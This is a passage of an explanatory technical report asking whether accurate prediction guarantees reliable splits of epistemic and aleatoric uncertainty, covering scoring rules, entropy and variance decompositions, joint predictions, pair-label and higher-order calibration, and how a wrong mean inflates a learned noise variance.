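# Does accurate prediction guarantee reliable estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty?

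## What accuracy measures and how uncertainty is split

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that measures how uncertain each prediction is. Many of its methods split this uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the outcome given the input, and it remains even if we know the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about those probabilities, and more data or a better model could reduce it. People act differently on the two, so a wrong split can lead to the wrong action even when the prediction is good.

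Suppose a clinic uses an image classifier that identifies the right skin condition in 95% of photographs, but for one new photograph it gives its leading diagnosis a probability of only 0.6. The picture may be too blurry to separate two similar conditions, in which case no model could do better from that image alone. Or it may be sharp but show a condition that was rare in the training set, in which case the 0.6 is itself a poor estimate. A nurse can fix the first problem by taking another picture, while the second requires a specialist now and more training images later. The 95% is an average over many photographs, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations for this one.

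### The two kinds of uncertainty

The usual definitions start from the true conditional distribution p(y|x), which gives the probability of each outcome y among all cases with input x. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the inherent randomness of this distribution. In the same paper, epistemic uncertainty arises because a learner does not know p(y|x) and has to estimate it from data.

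*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by comparing a coin toss, which can land heads or tails, with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic, because looking it up in a dictionary would remove it. The uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin is aleatoric and would remain however much one studied the coin.

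Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only relative to a fixed set of inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when a model has one feature but separate cleanly when it has a second. Adding the second feature removes the aleatoric uncertainty caused by the overlap, but the model then has a harder function to learn and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty rises. Similarly, the doubt about the clinic's blurry photograph is irreducible given that photograph, but a second photograph changes the input. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, go further and call the split a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

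### Three meanings of "predicts well"

The simplest measures of prediction quality are top-class accuracy, the share of cases in which the class given the highest probability is correct, and squared error, the average squared distance between the predicted and actual numbers. Both score only the predicted answer and ignore the uncertainty assigned to it. If class A has a true probability of 0.7 for some input, a model that gives it 0.7 and a model that gives it 0.9 both predict A and are both right 70% of the time. Similarly, two models with identical predicted means get the same squared error even if their predicted variances differ.

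A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies over many predictions. For example, outcomes to which it gives a probability of 0.9 occur 90% of the time. The common summary measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result depends on the choice of bins.

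Calibration does not always improve with accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that miscalibration had worsened in neural networks even as their classification error fell. That trend did not last. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) found that the most recent image classifiers at the time, notably those without convolutions (filters that slide over the image), were among the best calibrated.

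Calibration doesn't guarantee correct probabilities for individual inputs either, because it is a property of groups. Suppose class A has a true probability of 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.5 for the other half. A model that predicts 0.7 for every input is perfectly calibrated, since A occurs in 70% of cases, but its probability is wrong for each input.

A proper scoring rule closes this gap. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasting the observation's true distribution gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. They treat higher scores as better, while machine learning usually flips the sign and minimises a loss. Two widely used strictly proper rules are log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and the Brier score, which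 is the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

In the example, the model that always predicts 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.611, while a model that predicts the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.5, has an expected log loss of 0.509. The difference, 0.102, is the first model's average regret. Regret is the expected loss of a prediction minus the lowest possible expected loss for that input. That lowest loss is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. A strictly proper rule is therefore the most demanding of the three notions of predicting well, and it matters most in the rest of this report.

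### Two formulas for the split

All of these measures score one answer or one distribution per input. For a model that assigns weights to several possible explanations of the data, the distribution scored is the predictive distribution, which is the weighted average of their predictions. Averaging discards information, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate by comparing a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. The averaged probability of heads is one half for both, though there is no epistemic uncertainty about the first coin and a great deal about the second.

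To distinguish the two cases, a method needs a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible predictive distributions. In practice, this is often the separate outputs of a few networks. A decomposition is a formula that computes estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from this distribution. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) sets out the two decompositions that have become standard.

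The first applies to numerical outcomes and rests on the law of total variance. If θ stands for one member of the collection,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]).$$

The total variance is the mean of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means. The first term is the aleatoric estimate, and the second is the epistemic estimate. Suppose two networks predict a patient's length of stay. One gives a mean of 10 days with variance 4, and the other gives a mean of 14 days with variance 6. The aleatoric estimate is 5, the epistemic estimate is 4 (each mean lies 2 days from the average of 12), and the total is 9.

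Variance makes little sense for categories such as diagnoses, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) points out. Classification therefore mostly uses the second formula, which replaces variance with entropy. The entropy of a distribution is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The formula is

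$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x).$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right, the mean entropy of the members' own predictions, is the aleatoric estimate. The second, the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member, is the epistemic estimate. For a finite collection of members, the expectations become plain averages (*Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification*, 2026), so the calculation fits in a small table. For example, two members might give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, with one other class possible.

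| | Probability of class A | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| Second member | 0.7 | 0.611 |
| Mean of the two entropies | | 0.468 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.8 | 0.500 |

The total uncertainty is 0.500 nats, of which 0.468 is aleatoric and 0.032, or about 6%, is epistemic. A reader would conclude from these numbers that the input is noisy and that the model has learned nearly all there is to learn about it.

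The two formulas can give different results when the outcome is numerical. Suppose one member predicts a single peak around zero and another predicts two peaks, at −5 and +5. The two predictions have the same mean, so the variance formula gives an epistemic estimate of zero. Mutual information, the entropy formula's epistemic estimate, is positive because it depends on the whole shape of each distribution. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) stresses this advantage. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports that the entropy formula is also more widely used, though theorists dispute whether its terms really measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

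Mutual information is popular because it has a practical meaning, which is how much observing the outcome at x is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's weights. That makes it a natural guide for active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples worth labelling. Depeweg and colleagues compared it with selection by total uncertainty on three artificial problems. After 150 rounds, selection by mutual information, the epistemic estimate, gave a better test log-likelihood where the noise varied with the input (−1.79 against −1.92) and in a simulated control task with irregular noise (1.18 against 0.57). The results were nearly equal on a third problem, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty well is therefore useful, at least in small problems of this kind.

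### Where the second-order distribution comes from

Methods differ mainly in how they produce the set of predictions that the formulas take as input. A deep ensemble is several neural networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starts. The average of their predictions is the ensemble's prediction, and their disagreement is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard in benchmarks, but add that the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated.

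Bayesian neural networks put a probability distribution over the network's weights and update it with the data. Exact updating is infeasible for all but the simplest networks, so practitioners approximate it. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the true one, the Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of a single trained network, and Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples, which takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout takes the least computation of the common approximations. Dropout switches off random units during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards, runs the same input through the network many times, and treats the varying outputs as predictions from different networks.

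A variance head is an extra output with which a network predicts how noisy the target is for each input. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, trained such heads for tasks like estimating depth from a photograph, where a blank wall should give a much less certain answer than a richly textured scene. For a target y, a prediction ŷ and a predicted variance σ², the loss is

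$$\frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2.$$

A larger σ² reduces the first term of the loss, which penalizes prediction errors, but increases the second. The loss is lowest when σ² matches the typical squared error on similar inputs, so the training examples don't need uncertainty labels. A variance head alone estimates only aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal combined it with Monte Carlo dropout, which produces many pairs of means and variances, and then applied the variance formula.

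Evidential networks produce a second-order distribution in one pass. For classification, the network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over sets of class probabilities, and more total "evidence" in those parameters indicates less epistemic uncertainty. Distance-based methods instead measure how far a new input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation and use that distance as the epistemic signal. Some, such as Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, separately estimate aleatoric uncertainty using the entropy of the class probabilities.

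### Four sources of a model's error

A trained model can differ from p(y|x) for several reasons, and later arguments depend on which one applies. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish the truth, the best model in the chosen class, and the model that training produced.

A model class is misspecified when none of its models matches the truth. For example, a straight line cannot fit a wave, however much data there is. Large neural networks can approximate almost any function, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman, as well as Jiménez and colleagues, regard this error as minor for them. But this argument applies to the shape of the function, not the form of the noise. A network that outputs one bell curve per input cannot represent an outcome distribution with two peaks.

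Estimation bias is how far the trained model deviates, on average over repeated training, from the best model in its class. For example, a penalty on large weights, which nearly every practitioner uses in some form, may flatten the crests of the wave in every run, even though the class contains the right curve.

Optimisation error is the gap between the model that would minimise the training objective and the one that training reached. It occurs when the optimiser stops too early or settles in a poor region. It can overlap with estimation bias, because an error that recurs in the same direction in every run is also a bias on average.

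Finally, limited data adds uncertainty because a different sample of thirty points from the same wave would have given a different curve. This part of epistemic uncertainty shrinks most predictably as the sample grows.

Papers divide the sources of uncertainty in slightly different ways. Jiménez and colleagues have no separate category for optimisation error. Their "procedural uncertainty" covers everything that varies with the random start and the order of the data, including the random part of optimisation error. They also add a source outside the training problem, a shift between the training data and the cases the model is later used on. Their "approximation error", the distance from the truth to the best model in the class, can be confused with Hüllermeier and Waegeman's "approximation uncertainty", the distance from that best model to the trained one.

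### Why the true uncertainty is rarely observable

A prediction's error can be measured once the outcome is known, but ordinary data contain no true value against which to check an uncertainty estimate. Each input in a training set has one label, and a photograph labelled "eczema" is compatible with a true probability of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. Estimating a probability of 0.7 to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 320 independent labels of the same input. Pooling similar inputs provides enough labels but gives an average over the group, which can hide errors on individual inputs, as in the earlier example of the calibrated model with the wrong probability everywhere. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make this point about a patient who wants to know how reliable the test is in her case, not on average.

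Epistemic uncertainty is even harder to check. Its true size depends on how far the model is from p(y|x), which is unknown. The part that varies between training runs shows up only when the model is retrained repeatedly on fresh samples from the same source, which is rarely possible outside simulations.

Researchers therefore tend to judge epistemic estimates by whether they flag inputs unlike the training data, help select good examples to label, or improve accuracy when the model abstains on its most uncertain cases. Jiménez and colleagues object that success at these tasks does not establish that a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty correctly. Abstention, for instance, benefits from estimates of total uncertainty, so a method can do well at it even if it thoroughly mixes the two.

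## Mathematical arguments: equal scores, different decompositions

A score guarantees a decomposition into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty only if all models with that score have the same decomposition. Two models can have the same accuracy, calibration or log loss but different decompositions, as simple examples with a coin or two classes show.

### Accuracy depends only on the top class

Models that rank the same class first are equally accurate, whatever probability they give it. Suppose there are two classes, and the more likely one has a true probability of 0.6. One model predicts 0.6 for that class and another predicts 0.99, so their entropies are 0.673 and 0.056 nats. If each model is a single network with no second-order distribution, all of its entropy counts as aleatoric, and the overconfident network underestimates aleatoric uncertainty by more than 90%.

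This failure is easy to detect. The expected log loss is 0.673 for the correct prediction and 1.848 for the overconfident one, and a calibration check would also show that outcomes given a probability of 0.99 occur only 60% of the time. Detection is harder when the predicted probabilities are the same.

### Log loss and calibration depend only on the averaged prediction

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two agents that predict tosses of a possibly biased coin. The fixed-bias agent assumes that the probability of heads is exactly 2/3. The all-or-nothing agent assumes a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give heads a probability of 2/3 on a single toss, so any scoring rule for single tosses gives them the same score, however the coin lands. Yet the entropy formula classifies all of the fixed-bias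 agent's uncertainty as aleatoric and all of the all-or-nothing agent's as epistemic.

| | Fixed-bias agent | All-or-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on one toss | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Total uncertainty (nats) | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.637 | 0 |
| Epistemic estimate | 0 | 0.637 |
| Probability of two heads in a row | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Probability of ten tails in a row | 1/59,049 | 1/3 |

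The coin example generalizes to any predictive distribution over any number of classes. A second-order distribution with that average can put all its weight on the average itself, which makes the uncertainty entirely aleatoric. It can also spread its weight over predictions that each assign probability 1 to a single class, which makes the uncertainty entirely epistemic. Mixing these two second-order distributions in different proportions produces every split in between. The epistemic share can therefore be anything from 0% to 100% without changing the predictive distribution, so accuracy, calibration error, log loss and the Brier score stay the same.

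A training loss that compares only the averaged prediction with single labels is also the same for all of these second-order distributions, so it does not favor one over another. This is one source of the problems with evidential networks.

### One loss, two ingredients

Log loss also mixes the noise in the data with the model's own error. If p is the true distribution for an input and q is the predictive distribution, then

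$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log q(y)] = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q).$$

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and equals the regret. A test set gives an estimate of the sum but not of either term alone.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 50% to every scan in a large group. The scans might all be ambiguous, or half might clearly require a cast and half clearly not, but the model can't distinguish them. In both cases the model is calibrated and its log loss is 0.693. That loss is all noise in the first case and all regret in the second.

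Collecting more scans with one label each won't reveal which scenario is true, because half of the labels are positive in both. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that one cannot determine from single labels how close a model is to the true conditional distribution without making assumptions about that distribution. However, if another model reaches a loss of 0.3 on the same scans, at least 0.393 of the original loss was not noise. Failing to find a better model is only weak evidence that the loss is all noise, since the distinguishing feature may be one that nobody has tried.

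### What good prediction does guarantee

Both terms on the right of the loss equation are non-negative, so neither can exceed the expected log loss. If a model's expected log loss is 0.05 nats, the average noise and the model's average regret are each at most 0.05 nats. If the model is also calibrated across the full set of class probabilities, the average entropy of its predictions equals its expected loss. Its aleatoric and epistemic estimates then add up to 0.05 nats on average, so neither can be large except on a small share of inputs, and the split between them is in doubt mainly where their total is high.

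Zero regret is a stronger condition, because the divergence is zero only when the predictive distribution equals the true one. Near-zero regret also limits the error in each class probability, which Pinsker's inequality bounds in terms of the divergence. For example, a regret of 0.01 nats on an input means that no class probability is off by more than about 0.07.

When the predictive distribution is exactly right, its entropy is the true aleatoric uncertainty, but the entropy formula may still divide that total wrongly. If the coin really has a bias of 2/3, the all-or-nothing agent has zero regret on single tosses and the correct total of 0.637 nats, yet its aleatoric estimate is zero. A model with zero regret can understate the noise but cannot overstate it, because the entropy of an averaged prediction is never lower than the average entropy of the members. The understatement equals the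 model's epistemic estimate.

Accuracy gives a weaker guarantee through Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If a classifier with K classes has error rate e, then

$$H(Y \mid X) \le h(e) + e\log(K-1),$$

where H(Y|X) is the average true entropy and h(e) is the entropy of the yes-or-no question of whether the classifier is right. The last term covers the remaining question, which is what the label was in the cases where the classifier was wrong. At 99% accuracy with ten classes, the cap is 0.056 + 0.022, or about 0.078 nats, against a maximum of 2.303 for ten equally likely classes. So very high accuracy does establish that a task has little noise on average.

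The cap does not apply to individual inputs. One input in ninety could have a completely random label, with all ten classes equally likely, and the classifier would still reach 99% accuracy if it got everything else right. The cap also does not limit the model's own uncertainty estimates. A network that always assigns probability 0.11 to the correct class and about 0.099 to each of the other nine has perfect accuracy and a predicted entropy of 2.30 nats.

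The choice of test labels also matters. Many image benchmarks give each picture one cleaned-up label, which a model can match nearly always even when people disagree about the picture. In CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with at least 50 human labels each, Ahdritz and colleagues found a mean entropy of 0.17 among the labels. That can be well above the cap for 99% accuracy because the cap applies to the cleaned label, and a person's vote is a different outcome.

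### Joint predictions

The coin agents differ once they have to predict more than one toss of the same coin. After one head, the fixed-bias agent still gives the next head a probability of 2/3, while the all-or-nothing agent gives it a probability of 1. Suppose the coin always lands heads. On ten tosses taken together, the fixed-bias agent has a log loss of 4.05 and the all-or-nothing agent 0.41. If the coin's bias is instead 2/3, ten tosses will almost certainly include both heads and tails. The all-or-nothing agent gives such sequences a probability of zero, so its loss on them is infinite.

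Wen and colleagues therefore propose scoring joint predictions, which assign probabilities to several outcomes at once, as well as marginal predictions, which cover one outcome. They show why this matters for decisions with an example about choosing two of four films to recommend to a user of unknown taste. Two of the films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the user, and the other two each have a 50% chance. Choosing the two films with the highest individual probabilities leaves a chance of about 13% that the user likes neither. But the other two appeal to opposite types of user, which the four individual probabilities don't show, so the user will almost certainly enjoy at least one if both are recommended.

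They also prove a general bound for rewards that lie between 0 and 1 and depend on a given set of outcomes. Choosing the action that looks best under the model's joint prediction loses at most √(2d) in expected reward, where d is the expected divergence of that prediction from the ideal Bayesian one. If d is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. No such bound holds for marginal predictions. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some decision problem, a model can have a small marginal log loss and still lead to choices no better than random guessing.

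Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark in *The Neural Testbed* to measure how much real methods differ in this respect. It generates artificial two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs, using a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units to set the true probabilities. Because the researchers know these probabilities, they can estimate regret as well as log loss. They varied the noise over three levels and the training set size from 1 to 1,000 examples, tuned seven methods, and scored each on single test inputs and on sets of ten.

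| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Regret on one input | Joint regret on ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference (Bayes by Backprop) | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
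| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The values in the marginal columns barely differ between methods, but joint regret ranges from 0.947 to 1.375. A single network has no second-order distribution and treats every outcome as independent. The ordinary deep ensemble, which is regarded as a gold standard, hardly improves on it. Adding a prior function to each member (a random network that training doesn't change) cuts joint regret by about a quarter, with the largest gains when training data are scarce. The prior functions keep the members' predictions different where the data don't determine the answer. A hypermodel, which generates the weights of many networks from a random input, also does better than the ordinary ensemble. Markov chain Monte Carlo does best but requires orders of magnitude more computation,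 even on these toy problems.

The researchers then tested the methods on decisions. They motivate this with a choice between a fair coin and a coin that always lands the same way, with heads and tails equally likely. If each head earns a point, ten tosses of the fair coin earn 5 points on average. Tossing the unknown coin once, then keeping it if it lands heads and switching to the fair coin if it lands tails, earns 7.25 on average. In the larger experiment, each method repeatedly chose among 1,000 actions with unknown payoffs. Each time, it drew one plausible model from its second-order distribution and took the action that was best under that model. After 50,000 steps, the total reward a method had missed was highly correlated with its joint regret on the testbed, but not significantly correlated with its marginal regret.

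These test problems are small, and the network that generated the data resembled the networks that learned from it, though the ranking by joint regret stayed largely unchanged when the researchers changed the generator's activation function or width. A more serious limit is that joint regret scores the whole second-order distribution, not the accuracy of the aleatoric or epistemic estimate for each input. It is also hard to use in high dimensions, where randomly chosen inputs are mostly unrelated and very many of them may be needed to distinguish two methods.

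*Epistemic Neural Networks* describes a way to get good joint predictions with less computation than an ensemble. It attaches a small network, called an epinet, to a conventional one. The epinet takes the conventional network's internal features and a random vector, called the epistemic index, and its output is added to the conventional network's output. Each draw of the index gives a different prediction, so many draws act as an ensemble, while the conventional network, which takes most of the computation, runs only once. Training uses the ordinary loss on single labels, which does not determine the second-order distribution. The variation comes from a fixed prior network inside the epinet, and the data only reduce it. Osband and colleagues prove that in a linear model with Gaussian noise, this procedure approaches the exact Bayesian answer as the dimension of the index grows.

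For the main experiment, they froze ResNet image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added an epinet with a 30-dimensional index and a single hidden layer of 50 units. They compared this with ensembles of up to 100 separately trained ResNet-50 networks. Adding the epinet barely changed classification error or marginal log loss, but it lowered the joint log loss below that of the 100-network ensemble. The classifier and epinet together had fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's networks. As in the coin example, but now on real photographs, the same classifier had nearly equal marginal scores and very different joint scores with and without an epinet.

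### Learning from pairs of labels

Joint prediction across different inputs relies on the model's assumptions about how those inputs are related. Two independent labels for the same input provide more direct information. In the X-ray example, a second doctor's opinion on each scan would distinguish the scenarios, because the two opinions would disagree half the time if every scan were ambiguous and never if every scan were clear.

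Johnson and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. Their goal is second-order calibration, which means that among inputs a model treats alike, the true probabilities have a mean equal to the prediction and a variance equal to the model's epistemic variance. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration at predicting pairs of labels. For one class, the epistemic variance is the predicted probability that both labels belong to the class, minus the square of the predicted probability that a single label does. This is 4/9 − 4/9 = 0 for the fixed-bias coin agent and 2/3 − 4/9 = 2/9 for the all-or-nothing agent. The second value is the variance of a bias that equals 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise.

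The paper's title refers to another way to compute the same number, in which the model "cheats" by seeing one label before it predicts the other. If the model already has the right probabilities, the first label adds no information, because the two labels are independent given the input. If the label changes the prediction, the model did not have the right probabilities, and the size of the change gives the epistemic variance. For a calibrated model of pairs, at least 95% of inputs with an epistemic variance of 0.0005 have a true probability within 0.1 of the predicted one.

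Johnson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H. They first trained every model on a related set with three labels per picture, then used half of the CIFAR-10H pictures for further training and validation and the other half for testing. Each test picture had more than 50 labels, so they could compare each method's predicted epistemic variance with the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the annotators' votes. Some results, averaged over eight training runs, are below. SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

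| Method | Accuracy | Divergence from annotators | Predicted epistemic variance | Actual squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 94.9% | 0.15 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| SNGP | 94.9% | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.052 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 94.9% | 0.15 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Epinet | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.015 | 0.071 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 93.6% | 0.18 | 0.052 | 0.068 |

The deep ensemble and the two SNGP models have the same accuracy, the same divergence from the annotators and nearly identical actual gaps. But the ensemble underestimates its gap by a factor of almost four and ordinary SNGP by a factor of ten, while SNGP trained on pairs estimates its gap almost correctly. This is a clear case of equal predictions with unequal epistemic estimates. The epinet had a strong joint log loss on ImageNet but did not estimate epistemic variance accurately here, though the task, the training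 and the measure were all different.

In a harder version of the test, the researchers added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The ensemble's actual gap rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but its predicted variance stayed at 0.014 and its ordinary calibration error stayed at 0.03, so neither number reflected the model's much worse fit. The pair-trained SNGP predicted 0.153, and its actual gap was 0.150.

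The method also works for text, at least in a synthetic setting. The same researchers trained a small language model to make varied true statements about the digits of π. They scored each statement by how much more likely it became when the model was given the same statement as a first answer. A large increase suggests that the model lacked information, whereas a statement that is improbable only because many phrasings are possible gains little. Filtering by this score gave false-statement rates similar to or lower than those of other common filters. The score was unreliable when the first answer was malformed, and it sometimes took values that a calibrated model could never produce. For text, the guarantees assume calibrated predictions over every possible pair of sentences, which is a demanding requirement.

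### From pairs to higher-order calibration

Two labels per input are enough to estimate the average and variance of the true probabilities within a group, but not the rest of their distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore use k labels per input, which they call a k-snapshot. A model is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that get the same second-order prediction, the actual mixture of true distributions matches the predicted mixture. For the ambiguous X-rays, the mixture would be a single point at 50%, and for the clear ones it would be equal parts 0% and 100%.

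Under higher-order calibration, the entropy formula's aleatoric estimate equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over the inputs that received the same prediction. Its epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of those inputs' true distributions from their mean. Both results follow because the predicted and true mixtures are the same, so any average over one equals the same average over the other. Unlike the usual Bayesian guarantee, these results do not require the model class to contain the true distribution. Conversely, a model must be higher-order calibrated if its aleatoric estimates are correct in this averaged sense for every concave measure of entropy.

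The number of labels required per input depends on the uncertainty measure. For two classes, the Brier version of entropy is 4p(1 − p). Two independent labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so a group's average Brier entropy is twice its rate of disagreement, and two labels per input are enough to estimate it. Shannon entropy requires larger snapshots. In general, a model that is perfectly calibrated on k-snapshots (k labels per input) is within K/(2√k) of full higher-order calibration, where K is the number of classes. With two classes and 100 labels per input, that bound is 0.1. With ten classes and 50 labels, it is 0.71 on a scale that goes up to 2, so the general bound is weak for a dataset like CIFAR-10H, and the evidence there comes from experiments.

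Ahdritz and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet on single labels, sorted pictures into 100 bins by its predicted class and confidence, and used half of CIFAR-10H to learn the mixture of label distributions in each bin. On the other half, the error of the aleatoric estimate shrank as the snapshots included more labels per picture, and using more than two clearly helped. The pictures with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly taken from odd angles or tightly cropped, but easy for people to recognise. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly blurry or ambiguous. A clinic needs this distinction to choose between taking a new photograph and consulting a specialist. Ahdritz and colleagues obtained it by applying a correction after training, without changing the network.

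The main difficulty is getting several labels for each input. A crowd of annotators can supply several per picture, and a large model used to train a smaller one can supply as many as needed, but a patient's health outcome can be observed only once. The amount of data needed can also grow as fast as K to the power k. Because the guarantee is an average over a bin, a clear picture gets the same estimate as any blurry ones in its bin. Some of this averaging is unavoidable, because a model can't give different estimates for inputs it doesn't distinguish.

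### An objection to the formula itself

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the entropy formula can mislead even when it receives the right second-order distribution. A learner who knows nothing about a coin might represent this by treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The total uncertainty is then 0.693 nats, the highest possible. The formula assigns 0.500 nats (72%) to aleatoric uncertainty and 0.193 nats to epistemic uncertainty, even though the learner is completely ignorant of the coin's bias and has not seen a single toss.

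A learner who knows that the coin always lands on the same side, but not which side, has ruled out every bias except two. Yet mutual information assigns all 0.693 nats to epistemic uncertainty, more than three times as much as for complete ignorance. This violates what Wimmer and colleagues consider a basic requirement, that epistemic uncertainty be highest under complete ignorance. They also want epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when a second-order distribution moves without changing its spread, and mutual information doesn't meet this requirement either. Two ensemble members that predict 0.4 and 0.6 yield an epistemic estimate of 0.020 nats, while members that predict 0.8 and 1.0, which are just as far apart, yield 0.075.

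Whether these are faults depends on what epistemic uncertainty is meant to measure. If the truth is a random draw from the second-order distribution, mutual information is the average regret of the averaged prediction. Learning which side the same-side coin lands on would remove all uncertainty about the next toss. Learning the bias of the completely unknown coin would remove only 0.193 nats on average, because the toss stays quite uncertain under most biases. Mutual information therefore suits someone who wants to know how much the predictions could improve, but not someone who wants to measure ignorance about the bias itself.

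The objection to the aleatoric estimate is harder to answer. The unknown coin's true entropy could be anything from 0 to 0.693 nats, and a coin with a bias of 0.95 has an entropy of only 0.199. The estimate of 0.500 would be the correct average for a mint that produces all biases equally often, and higher-order calibration guarantees this kind of average correctness. But a learner who knows the mint's output and a learner who knows nothing get the same 0.500, and in either case it may be far off for the particular coin. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that whenever there is epistemic uncertainty, we should expect the aleatoric estimate to be compromised too, by an unknown amount. They add that practical ensembles, with only five to ten members, sample the second-order distribution too coarsely, which distorts the epistemic estimate in particular.

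## Mathematical arguments: how a wrong model is counted as noise

Wimmer and colleagues expect epistemic uncertainty to distort the aleatoric estimate by an unknown amount. When the outcome is a number and the model is trained with the usual loss, simple algebra gives the size and direction of the distortion. Training adds the model's squared error to its noise estimate, so a model can predict well on average, overstate the noise and report almost no epistemic uncertainty.

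### The best variance for a wrong mean

Suppose the outcomes at an input x have a true mean f(x) and a true noise variance σ²(x). A network with a variance head predicts a mean m(x) and a variance v(x), and training minimises the loss that Kendall and Gal used. Averaged over the possible outcomes at x, that loss is

$$L(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(y-m)^2]}{2v} + \frac{1}{2}\log v.$$

The distance y − m is the sum of the noise, y − f, and the error of the predicted mean, f − m. When we square the sum, the cross term 2(y − f)(f − m) averages to zero, because the noise averages to zero and f − m is a fixed number. The expected squared distance is therefore S = σ² + (f − m)². The derivative of the loss with respect to v is −S/(2v²) + 1/(2v), which is zero when v equals S. So the best variance for a given mean is

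$$v^*(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-m(x)\big)^2.$$

For example, if patients of a certain kind stay 10 days on average with a variance of 4, and a model predicts a mean of 13 days, its loss is lowest when it predicts a variance of 4 + 3² = 13. The loss depends only on how far outcomes fall from the predicted mean, and that distance is the same whether it comes from noise or from an error in the mean.

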